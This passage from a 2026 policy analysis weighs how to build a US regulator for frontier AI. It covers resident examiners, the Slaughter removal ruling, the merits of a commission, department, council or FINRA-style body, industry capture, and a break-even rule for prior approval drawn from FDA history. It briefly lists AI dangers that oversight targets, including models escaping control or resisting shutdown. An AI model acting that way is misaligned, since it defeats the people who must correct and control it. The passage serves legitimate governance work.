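A separate federal team tests the model itself. Unicorn gives 45 days' notice before its staff start using a new model, and specialists from a national laboratory then have 30 days to test a version without its safeguards. If they find nothing, Unicorn can go ahead. In the story, the specialists discover that the model is better at cyberattacks than Unicorn's own tests had suggested. The lead examiner sends a letter, and Unicorn has seven days to propose a remedy. Meanwhile, it has to stop using the model internally, because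 it had promised to in its published safety framework.

This can produce a pause without an emergency order, but only if the company's promises are strict enough. To address this, Americans for Responsible Innovation would have the regulator set minimum standards and approve each framework. It is harder to deal with a company that disputes the result and keeps using the model. In the scenario, a separate emergency power covers that case, so a pause order would still be needed even with examiners.

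The banking record shows why someone must be able to make companies fix the problems that supervisors find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough. Examiners can also grow too close to the people they work beside, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally limits its resident inspectors to seven years at one plant.

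Staffing would be expensive by the standards of current AI oversight. Assigning 10 to 12 examiners to each of twelve companies would take 120 to 144 people. Thomas estimates that a very good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. If every examiner cost that much, the teams would cost up to $144 million a year, more than fourteen times the budget of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The actual cost would be lower, since many examiners could be accountants, security specialists or lawyers.

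Kelly and Americans for Responsible Innovation both borrow the resident team of examiners from bank supervision, but neither would give examiners a true systemic-risk mandate. Their lists of dangers include a model helping to build a weapon, attacking computers or escaping control, but not an ordinary fault in a model that thousands of organisations depend on. Examiners working from either list might see the Tuesday update coming and have no duty to report it. Congress could fix this by adding customers' dependence to the list and giving examiners access to data from cloud firms.

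A private version of the resident team already exists. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, much the same access as its own employees. The company compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

Unlike bank examiners, METR can publish what it finds. But it has access only by agreement with Anthropic, and Anthropic's competitors have no legal duty to give anyone access on the same terms. If METR concluded that a new model was too dangerous to release and Anthropic disagreed, METR could warn the public but could not stop the release.

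## Who should hold the powers: commission, department, council or supervised industry body

METR can warn the public about a dangerous model, but stopping a release takes legal authority, which Congress could give to any of four kinds of body. A multi-member commission, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), decides by vote, and its members serve fixed terms. An office in a department, such as the FDA, works under a cabinet secretary. A council, such as FSOC, consists of the heads of existing agencies. A self-regulatory organisation, such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) for securities brokers, is funded by its industry and writes and enforces binding rules for it under government supervision.

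Whichever body Congress chooses will need people who understand frontier models and the money to pay them. It will have to act quickly, resist pressure from both the president and the developers, and answer to the public for its mistakes. Until this year, the usual argument for a commission was that a president could not easily control it, but a Supreme Court decision on June 29 removed most of the basis for that argument.

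### Trump v. Slaughter

The FTC has five commissioners, who serve seven-year terms. By law, the president could remove one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor*. That 1935 Supreme Court decision went against President Roosevelt for firing an FTC commissioner without cause.

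In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6-3 for Trump and overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, who needs subordinates to carry out the laws. He argued that a president who cannot remove those subordinates does not control them, and that voters then cannot fairly blame the president for what they do. He concluded that anyone who exercises executive power must be removable at will.

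The 1935 Court had avoided this conclusion by describing the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial, a description Roberts rejected. He wrote that an agency that carries out a law against private parties exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". He pointed to three things the FTC does: it writes rules with the force of law, it investigates companies and judges cases against them itself, and it sues for penalties in federal court. An AI board that set safety standards, refused to approve models and fined developers would do at least the first two.

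The Court did not define the outer limits of executive power. It left open whether Congress can protect the judges of specialised courts, such as the Tax Court, and accepted that some bodies exercise no executive power. It contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". Congress might therefore still be able to protect the members of a body that only tested models and published the results, but probably not the members of one that orders developers to stop.

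The main exception is the Federal Reserve. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court refused to let Trump remove a Fed governor while her case continued. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that the majority placed the Fed among bodies that do not exercise executive power. The vote was 5-4, and Roberts relied on the Founders' view that politics should not interfere with monetary policy, according to Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026). The dissenters in *Slaughter* reasonably asked why only monetary policy should get this treatment. Still, an AI board could not easily claim the exception, since it would have no equivalent of the early republic's national banks, which the Court cited.

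This is a problem for designs that borrow the Federal Reserve's independence. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a student proposal from Dartmouth College by Verma, Salha and colleagues, would create a department whose review board certified AI systems while insulated from short-term politics. A president could now probably fire the board's members just before a vote. If Congress protected them from removal anyway, a court would probably strike down that clause and leave the rest of the statute in force, as the Supreme Court has done with other agencies.

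The majority also made an argument about accountability that supporters of an AI board should take seriously. Roberts wrote that insulating an agency from the president often makes it more subservient to Congress. If a president fires the officials who wanted to recall a model, and the model then causes a disaster, voters can blame the president, but only if they know about the decision. Much of what the government has decided about frontier models this year has been secret.

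### What is left of the case for a commission

Congress can still make a commission harder for the president to pressure. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several methods, including Senate confirmation, a quorum (a minimum number of members who must be present) and a supermajority vote. The Court has never questioned general procedural rules like these. If the law reserves some seats for the opposition party, a supermajority rule can require the president's appointees to get at least one opposition member's vote.

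The effect of these rules depends on the power they protect. Suppose an AI commission has five members, two of them from the opposition party, and needs four votes to act. If the president fires those two, the remaining three cannot approve anything, so under a prior-approval law no new model can go on sale. Developers would press the president to fill the seats, and the Senate could refuse weak nominees. Under a law that lets developers release models unless the commission objects, the same dismissals would leave the commission unable to object, and developers could keep releasing models.

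Congress could avoid the deadlock by basing the required number of votes on the members then in office, as Dodd-Frank does for FSOC, but then the president's three appointees could decide everything alone. A four-vote rule could also delay emergency action, because a commission may need days to agree. The chair could issue a temporary order that lapses unless the other members confirm it.

A commission would still have some advantages over a single official. Its members could include specialists in computer security, biology and machine learning, and a member who lost a vote could publish a dissent. In 2023, Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch proposed a five-member commission for digital platforms, with some authority over AI. Their design made more sense when presidents could fire commissioners only for cause.

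### An office in a department, or a new department

An office in an existing department could start work sooner than a new agency, and a cabinet secretary can issue an order quickly. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would put an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, which already employs the government's main AI testers. The Secretary would keep the power to issue emergency orders.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a June blueprint for federal legislation, would also build on those testers. It proposes making CAISI, as CAISSI was then called, permanent by statute, with a director who reports to the Commerce Secretary or another cabinet-level official. The centre would get access to classified computers, faster hiring and temporary staff from industry. It would take on new duties gradually, as it gained the people to carry them out. It would also certify private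 organisations to check developers between releases, particularly on recursive self-improvement.

The centre could not block a model, so the blueprint describes a board with much of the expertise but none of the four powers. In a detailed commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) calls the evaluator a well-funded government testing team attached to a disclosure requirement. Khan also questions the plan to certify private assessors. Governments usually certify private assessors when their own staff cannot handle the work, but with roughly five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently.

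Money would remain a problem. Khan reports that an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan implied about $100 million a year for the centre, ten times its present budget. Testing a finished model is fairly cheap compared with training it, but hiring experts and setting up classified computers is expensive. Thomas puts the price of a very good AI engineer at $1 million, so the whole sum would pay for only 100 of them. Federal pay rules would not allow such salaries, and Khan notes that the hiring powers OpenAI wants would speed up recruitment without closing the pay gap with industry.

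An office in a department can have more autonomy than the FDA. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is part of the Treasury, but it is funded by fees from banks and sets its own pay scale. The Treasury Secretary may not intervene in its cases. Congress could set up an AI office the same way to protect it from a secretary worried about a company's investment plans, although the president could still fire the office's head.

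Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want a separate cabinet-level agency. Under their *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and enforce a ban on superintelligence. Companies that evaded the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", and people could go to prison for up to 20 years. An expert advisory board would assist the agency but could not overrule it.

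The best argument for this design is that AI safety would be the agency's only job, whereas a Commerce Secretary also has to promote American exports. Sanders and Casar would pause advanced AI development until the agency was running and had clear rules. New agencies usually take a long time to start, and companies can often benefit from the delay. With the pause in place, developers would instead want the agency open as soon as possible.

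The ban is much broader than its name suggests. It covers any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, this might include models already on sale. If so, the agency would spend its first months either ordering the destruction of products that millions of people use or arguing that Congress intended a narrower ban. The agency's head would be an ordinary cabinet secretary, so a president who opposed the ban could, with the Senate's consent, appoint someone unwilling to enforce it.

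### What happened at CAISSI

The recent history of CAISSI shows how little protection an office has without a statute. In April its new director lost the job within days of starting. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since, according to ABC News.

Also in April, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarises a report by The Information. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November, however, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to one of its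 offices informally.

The accounts differ on how formal the arrangement is, but neither version would have required a change in the law. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both outcomes are possible. OpenAI's blueprint had asked the White House to coordinate the centre's staffing and resources, which is different from hearing its results first.

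Suppose the centre found that a popular American model could help a novice make a pathogen, just as the developer was about to announce a large factory with the president. If the results went only to the White House, the public might never see them. A statute could require the centre to send each result to the developer, the Secretary and congressional committees on the same day. The president could still fire the director afterwards, but the committees would already have the finding.

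A commission would have done somewhat better in this case, because firing a commissioner is a public act, while moving three officials to another office can go almost unnoticed. The White House could not reassign employees of a private self-regulatory body, since they would not work for the president, but it could put pressure on the body's supervisor.

Even ordinary civil servants may now have less job protection. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that *Slaughter* contains "exceptionally broad" language and no exception for the civil service, although other precedents still protect it. The Court did not decide whether civil servants keep their protection, so for now a government scientist who reports an unwelcome test result cannot be sure how safe the job is.

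### A council of existing agencies

Expertise is a stronger argument for a council than FSOC's record suggests. The NSA understands hacking, the Energy Department's laboratories understand nuclear weapons, and the health agencies understand pathogens. No single AI office could hire all their experts, many of whom work with secrets they cannot share with a new agency. Khan points out that the government lacks working arrangements for using these agencies' expertise and data to evaluate AI models. A council could create them, and its members already have budgets and staff.

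A council would be a poor place to put the power to stop a model. Members would have to agree on evidence that some of them were not cleared to see, and each could blame the others for a late decision. After *Slaughter*, a council would not offer much independence either, since a president who can fire nearly all its members can usually get the vote he wants. The Financial Stability Oversight Council at least has one more independent member, the chair of the Federal Reserve.

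The administration has already been running something like an informal council, and in June its members disagreed over who should lead the response to Fable 5. A formal council with a named chair would have settled who led. Such a council would work best as a source of advice and secret test material for whichever body decides on pauses and recalls.

### The FINRA-style plans

This summer the industry's preferred answer was a supervised body of its own. Walker (2026) announced Google's version on June 25 in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. The body would set safety standards and verify voluntary audits. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* calls it a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO, and cites as examples FINRA, state bar associations, the American Medical Association and the body that sets reliability standards for the electricity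 grid. The American Medical Association is a weak example because state boards, not the association, license doctors.

Less than three weeks later, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them to enter the American market, which would give the body a form of prior approval.

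Hassabis would decide which models to cover by how they score on regularly updated benchmarks, not by how much computing power went into them. The rules would apply to foreign and open models but exempt models below the frontier. The body, which does not exist yet, would eventually write its own secret tests so that developers could not train for them. If the danger became serious enough, it could coordinate a slowdown among developers. Hassabis wanted a board with a majority of independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and hoped to have the body working by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

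The other large developers liked the idea of federal standards, but not all of them wanted this form. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency, like the FAA, that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Altman favours an American-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, though he also praised Hassabis's plan.

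Bessent helped draft a plan for a regulator like FINRA that would report to the SEC. A Bloomberg story in Claims Journal said the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it in July. Bloomberg could not establish what tests the regulator would use, who would pay for it, or how the SEC would oversee AI companies. The administration later circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

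The SEC is an odd choice for a technical subject, but it has supervised industry bodies for decades. It has explicit authority to delegate powers to them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has similar authority over the grid's standards body, although Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) describes the SEC as the only federal agency with such authority. Neither agency's statute covers AI safety, so Congress would have to act before the new body could bind anyone.

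### How Thomas would build it

Thomas had proposed a FINRA for AI in April, before Google did, and published the most detailed design in July. Any company with a model trained using at least 10^26 operations would have to join. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them, and companies offering open-weight models would answer directly to the government supervisor. The supervisor would also set the membership threshold, because existing members would be tempted to set it in their own favor.

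Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. An independent governor could have no significant business relationship with a member company. The companies would elect the industry governors together, so that no firm had its own seat. Terms would be staggered and longer than four years, and only the board could remove a governor. This last rule is central to Thomas's answer to *Slaughter*, since a president cannot fire the governors of a private body.

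A new governor would need votes from a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the independent ones, and the supervisor could veto any candidate. Thomas wants governors whom both sides respect, but the rule would also let the industry keep out its critics. On a board with five industry governors and seven independent ones, three industry governors could block any candidate. Because there are only about five frontier developers, electing the industry governors might not dilute any one firm's influence much.

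The arrangement's independence from the president is also less secure than it looks. Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees company auditors, as a private nonprofit, but the SEC appoints its members. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated them as government officers and struck down their protection from removal. The more say the government had in choosing an AI board's governors, the more the board would resemble the PCAOB. The risk of a similar ruling would be greatest at the start, when Thomas would have Congress name the first independent governors or leave the choice to a committee that included the supervisor.

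**Writing rules.** Technical staff would draft the rules, the board would vote on them, and the supervisor would have to approve them before they took effect. Thomas expects industry to write rules faster and better than a government agency, but sees that members might write one easy set and stop. The supervisor could therefore request a rule on a subject by a deadline and impose its own if the response was inadequate. This combines the energy commission's power to order its grid body to propose a standard with the SEC's power to rewrite the rules of the bodies it supervises. To keep a politically motivated supervisor from taking over, Thomas would limit the subjects on which it could change rules, require public comment and written reasons, and allow appeals to the courts.

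Models would have to pass safety tests before use, including internal use. The industry body could order extra tests or closer monitoring. A company could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor, then to a federal court. Thomas thinks members would support enforcement because they want someone to check their rivals. This is plausible when a rule costs one firm more than another, but less so when all of them find it expensive. As a precaution, the supervisor could also act against a company directly and punish the body for failing to enforce its own rules.

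The supervisor would handle large fines and suspensions of released models, so the power to recall a model would stay with a government agency whose leaders the president can fire. The private board would be independent mainly in testing and rule-writing.

A supervised industry body could pay engineers what companies pay them. A levy on firms that sell computing power would fund it, and those firms would pass the cost on to their customers. No developer could threaten to stop paying, and the levy would also cover foreign and open-weight models running on American computers. If the firms earned $200 billion a year from computing, a levy of 0.1 percent would raise $200 million, twenty times CAISSI's budget. Congress would set a minimum and a maximum rate, and the supervisor would approve the body's budget.

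Thomas would put the supervisor in the Commerce Department, built around the part of CAISI that tests models and separated from NIST. The SEC lacks the technical staff and security clearances, and a new agency could take years to set up. Thomas admits that Congress could in theory give a government regulator the same advantages as a private one, but says it has never done so. The bank regulators are a partial counterexample because they collect fees from industry and offer higher pay, although they don't pay anyone $1 million to test software. The ability to offer salaries that high is probably the best practical argument for a private body.

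Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...*, draws a more cautious lesson from finance and would allow industry bodies a narrow role under public oversight but not let them replace it. Thomas's design comes fairly close to this on paper, because the supervisor can change any rule and enforce it without the body's help. Google's audits would be voluntary, so a developer could decline one.

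### How industry captures a regulator

Capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. It does not require bribery, and the people involved may think they are doing a good job. An AI regulator could be captured in at least four ways.

Money is the most obvious way for an industry to influence its regulator. Drug companies' fees pay for most of the FDA's human drug programme, and an AI regulator funded by five large companies would depend more on each one. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) compares industry funding with the way credit-rating agencies were paid before 2008. Banks paid the agencies to rate the mortgage securities they sold, so a strict agency could lose work to a more lenient one.

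The comparison with rating agencies fits a single compulsory body less well, because developers could not switch to a competitor as banks could. The danger is greater with the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, which would compete for developers as clients. Congress could reduce it by having the government assign verifiers or by requiring developers to change them every few years.

*Future jobs* in industry are harder to deal with. Khan argues that a good evaluator must hire people who have worked at frontier developers, because hardly anyone else has the skills. Many will expect to go back. An examiner who hopes to earn three times as much at a company next year has a reason not to make enemies there, even if the company never mentions a job. Khan suggests barring staff from cases involving their former employers and making them wait before returning to industry. A long wait would also discourage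 good candidates, so a regulator that imposed one would probably have to pay its staff more.

Thomas would borrow some employees from member companies to help draft rules, which keeps expertise current but lets people with a company's interests shape the rules. His idea of licensing developers' safety officers is better. They would personally sign off on tests and, like actuaries, belong to a professional body outside the company. An officer who refused to sign a misleading report would still have a licence to work elsewhere.

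Regulators also rely on companies for information. According to Nguyen and colleagues, developers now give outside testers access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, and can refuse it. A tester who publishes something embarrassing may not get access to the next model. Nguyen and colleagues propose requiring developers to commit money and access together for several years, including access to unreleased models.

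The dependence extends to deciding what to measure. OpenAI wants the government to work with developers on a measure of recursive self-improvement, using figures the developers supply. Khan warns that whoever defines the measure decides what counts as dangerous. If it counted only research that AI systems did with no human involved, a company could reduce its score to zero by having one employee approve each experiment with a click, while its models did the same work. Khan proposes publishing the methods, having independent experts check them, and leaving the final wording to the government.

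Finally, existing companies can write rules that suit themselves. A rule that every developer must keep an emergency centre staffed all night, at $20 million a year, would cost a company with $20 billion in revenue 0.1 percent of it, and a new company with $50 million 40 percent. Such a rule might be sensible and still protect the large company from competition, so it can be hard to tell good regulation from capture. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for a complicated approval process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

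Companies can also influence what the rules are about. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. Khan makes a similar point about OpenAI, whose blueprint limits safety to catastrophic dangers and leaves out privacy, fraud and lost jobs. That limit is reasonable for a board with power to recall models, since few people would want an emergency order over a biased hiring tool, but it is less reasonable if Congress also stops states from dealing with the harms left out.

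### Why a majority of independent governors is not enough

Nguyen and colleagues think the current plans expect too much from the board's membership. They do not object to a body modelled on FINRA, and they think the choice of form was never the hard part. Two of the three have held senior AI posts at the NSA and NIST.

There have been worries at FINRA about "composition drift", in which the public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest. A professor might join an AI board with no ties to industry and later accept free computing power from a developer for a laboratory. Depending on how the rules define a business relationship, the professor might still count as independent. After several such cases, the board would still have the same majority of independent members on paper.

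One proposal would divide the work among separate organisations with separate funding. One organisation, which would take no money from AI companies, would define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Industry would pay for shared testing equipment and software. Research institutions and nonprofits with different strengths would do the evaluations, such as RAND for national security and the Center for Democracy & Technology for civil rights. A company that influenced one organisation would then have less effect on the others.

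Nguyen and colleagues also point out that, unlike FINRA, a body testing unreleased models from every developer would hold some of the most valuable secrets in the country. Foreign spies would certainly try to steal them, and some of the body's own findings would be too dangerous to publish. They want rules in place from the first day that specify which findings are public, which go only to the developer and which are classified, and they expect secrecy to spread without such rules. They would also reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups, although giving foreign officials access to classified results would take careful negotiation.

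Their plan is better at preventing capture than at making decisions. They do not say which organisation could block a release, and each of the three separately funded bodies could reasonably assume that another was handling an urgent problem. Thomas's single body with a government supervisor would be quicker. Congress could combine parts of the two plans by keeping Thomas's supervisor and appeals, using public money for the safety standards, and barring governors from accepting anything of value from a developer during their terms and for some time afterwards.

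### Dividing the powers between them

The table compares the four forms as their supporters would probably build them.

| | Commission | Office in a department | Council of agencies | Supervised industry body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Must hire its own | Has CAISSI's testers, but few of them | Strong in cyber, nuclear and biological threats | Can pay industry salaries |
| Speed | Needs a vote | One official can act | Probably the slowest | Quick on rules, slower on serious penalties |
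| Independence from the president | Weak since *Slaughter* | Weak | Weak | Better for its board than its supervisor |
| Independence from industry | Exposed to lobbying and job offers | The same, and Commerce also promotes business | Fairly good, since members have other work | Poor without strong safeguards |
| Funding | Congress or fees | Congress or fees | Members' own budgets | Levy on industry |
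| Accountability | Public votes and dissents | One named official | Members can blame each other | Through the supervisor and courts |

Congress could divide the work among several bodies, since no one form suits all of it. Emergency orders need a single official who can act quickly and be held responsible, which favours a department. After *Slaughter*, the president would have the final say over such an official in any of the government forms anyway. Technical testing needs high salaries and some distance from the White House, which favours a private or specially funded body. The council's specialists could supply secret tests to both bodies.

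If Congress divides the work this way, the testers should send their findings to Congress and to the official who can stop the model at the same time. The official might have a good reason to leave a model in use despite a bad result, such as hospitals depending on it, but would have to give that reason to people who had also read the result.

Thomas thinks the private part could begin before Congress acts. The president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives companies some protection from antitrust suits when they cooperate for national defence. Government agencies could then limit their AI purchases to companies that followed the agreed standards. That would give most large developers a reason to join, but a developer that cared little about government contracts could leave as soon as a test result threatened an important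 release.

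## Whether prior approval costs more than it saves

If a developer can abandon voluntary testing when a result threatens an important release, Congress has a reason to make review compulsory. But compulsory review also delays the benefits of safe models.

### Four premises and two kinds of error

The argument for prior approval depends on four premises:

1. Some releases could cause grave harm.
2. Developers give that harm too little weight when they decide whether to release a model.
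3. A review would catch enough of the dangerous models.
4. The harm avoided is greater than the cost of delay.

Someone can accept the first three and still reject approval because of the fourth. The third depends on AI tests, which are not yet reliable. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2026) disputes the second, pointing out that no law made Anthropic restrict its Mythos model in April. The company found the danger in its own tests and gave access to a small group of firms, including Amazon and Google, so they could strengthen their defences. This is good evidence about one company and a danger that was easy to demonstrate, but it is weaker evidence about a developer that is short of money, or about a danger that would mostly affect people who are not its customers.

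A regulator can make the mistake of approving a harmful product or of withholding a good one. For a given amount of evidence, a stricter standard makes the first mistake less likely and the second more likely. More evidence can reduce both risks, but it takes time to collect.

The public notices the harm from approving a bad drug much more than the harm from delaying a good one. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an article from the Foundation for Economic Education, argues that newspapers can name the victims of a bad drug, while patients who die waiting for a good one lie in an "invisible graveyard". Regulators therefore have a reason to be too cautious. An AI board would have the same reason, since nobody could identify the patients whom a delayed model would have helped. The pressure to be cautious might be weaker, though, because the large company whose product was delayed could complain loudly.

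### A break-even rule

Reviewing a model is worthwhile when

*p × d × H > B × m + F*

On the left, *p* is the probability that the model has a grave flaw, *d* is the chance that the review detects the flaw and prevents the harm, and *H* is the harm the flaw would otherwise do. On the right, *B* is the monthly benefit of the new model, *m* is the delay in months, and *F* is the expected loss from false alarms, in which the board holds back a safe model for longer.

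The monthly benefit should include only the improvement over what people already have. If users would get $10 billion a month of value from a new model and $9 billion from the old one, a month's delay costs them $1 billion.

The table applies the rule to two imaginary models, with invented numbers. Model A is a slightly better version of an assistant already on sale, and Model B is a large advance, including in biology. In both cases the review takes two months and catches half of all grave flaws. The board also has a 10 percent chance of holding back a safe model for another five months.

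| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a grave flaw | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Harm from the flaw | $500 billion | $2 trillion |
| Expected harm avoided | $0.125 billion | $20 billion |
| Monthly benefit of the model | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| Cost of two months' delay | $2 billion | $6 billion |
| Expected cost of false alarms | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Total cost of review | $2.5 billion | $7.5 billion |

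Reviewing Model A costs 20 times what it saves. Even if the board caught every flaw and finished in a week, the review would cost more than it saved. Reviewing Model B saves more than twice what it costs. It would still be worthwhile if the delay grew to six months or if the board caught only one flaw in five.

The probability and size of the harm therefore decide the result. People might disagree about whether a review would take one month or six, or catch 20 percent of flaws or 80 percent, but their estimates of the chance of a disaster can easily differ by a factor of 100, and their estimates of its severity by nearly as much. With Model B's other numbers, the review breaks even at a probability of about 1 in 133, and nobody can currently measure the probability precisely enough to tell whether it is above or below that.

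The rule favours selective review. A board should spend its time on models that may have dangerous new abilities and let routine updates through after a quick check.

### New drugs after 1962

Economists have tried to measure several of these quantities for drugs. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) studied the 1962 law that made companies prove their drugs were effective. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

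Peltzman estimated what would have happened without the law by building a statistical model from data for 1948 to 1962. The model predicted the number of new drugs from prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already developed. For the years after 1962 it predicted about 41 new drugs a year, so Peltzman attributed the whole drop to the law.

The drop could still have helped patients if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had fooled doctors before 1962, sales of new drugs should have fallen as doctors learned from experience, but on the whole they did not fall much. He estimated that the law cost consumers $300 million to $400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never appeared, and another $50 million from weaker price competition. It saved them at most about $139 million a year on ineffective drugs, and probably less than half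 of that. The net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

Some of Peltzman's data support the law. Using evaluations by the American Medical Association, Peltzman classed 16 of 80 drugs from 1960-62 as possibly ineffective or no better than a cheaper alternative, compared with 9 of 94 after the law. The share fell by about half, though the drop just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The paper left drug safety to a separate study, in which Peltzman concluded that counting unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs made the law look worse.

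The FDA and other critics objected that research might have become harder because companies had already made the easy discoveries. Grabowski and Vernon addressed this in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977) by comparing the United States with Britain, where regulation was lighter. If companies were running out of discoveries, it should have affected both countries. The cost of producing a new drug rose in both but rose more in the United States, and Grabowski and Vernon estimated that regulation alone had roughly doubled the American cost. Peltzman was therefore probably right that the law reduced innovation, but too confident in blaming it for the whole decline.

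The economist Casey Mulligan returned to the question in *Peltzman Revisited*, using two cases in which the FDA had made approval easier. After the FDA eased its rules for generic drugs in 2017, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. The quick approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had even larger benefits. A month's delay does great harm when a product can end an ongoing disaster, so an AI board would need a fast way to approve models that people needed in an emergency.

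Peltzman's method would work badly for AI because it measures what a product is worth to its buyers and leaves out harm to everyone else. But his warning about missing products does apply. A board would not see the models that investors had refused to fund because approval looked too slow or uncertain.

### Faster reviews and drug safety

The user-fee programme of 1992 sped up the FDA's reviews. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that getting drugs sooner was worth 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. It also estimated the harm from drugs that were submitted under the programme and later left the market for safety reasons. Its upper bound, which it described as extreme, was about 56,000 years of life. In dollars, Philipson and Sun estimated a gain of $18 billion to $31 billion and a safety cost of at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion.

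That upper bound was probably too low, because it relied on voluntary reports to the FDA, which miss most cases. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx alone had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease. If 44 percent of those patients died, each losing 16 years of life, even the lower figure implies a loss of about 620,000 years, twice the highest estimate of the gain from faster reviews.

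Another FDA official dismissed Graham's figures because they came from a model that relied on many assumptions. A slower review might not have saved those patients, since the clearest evidence against Vioxx emerged only after approval. Still, the dispute shows how one rare failure can reverse the result of a cost-benefit study. This problem would be worse for AI, because the largest possible failure is much bigger than Vioxx and there are no past cases from which to estimate it.

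The programme's target dates also changed when the FDA made its decisions. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that a priority drug still under review was eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month, just before the deadline, as in the fourth. (Daniel Carpenter also co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*) Among 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's strongest label warning and 6.9 times the odds of leaving the market for safety reasons. The researchers suspected that reviewers were rushing the final discussions about labels and risks, but accepted that the deadlines might do more good than harm overall.

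Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the data after correcting what they said were clear errors and allowing for other explanations, and found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was no longer robust or statistically significant. A later study of 222 drugs by Nicholas Downing, Joseph Ross and colleagues, *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), again found more problems among drugs approved near a deadline. It also found fewer than half as many among those reviewed in under 200 days, so speed alone is unlikely to be the cause. Easy applications may finish early while doubtful ones take until close to the deadline, and the doubtful drugs would have had more problems anyway.

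An AI board with a 30-day limit could also make its hardest decisions on the last day. The risk would be greatest under a rule like the one in OpenAI's blueprint, which lets the developer release the model if the government misses the deadline. Congress could instead let reviewers extend the deadline once, if they publish a reason.

### What drug approval misses

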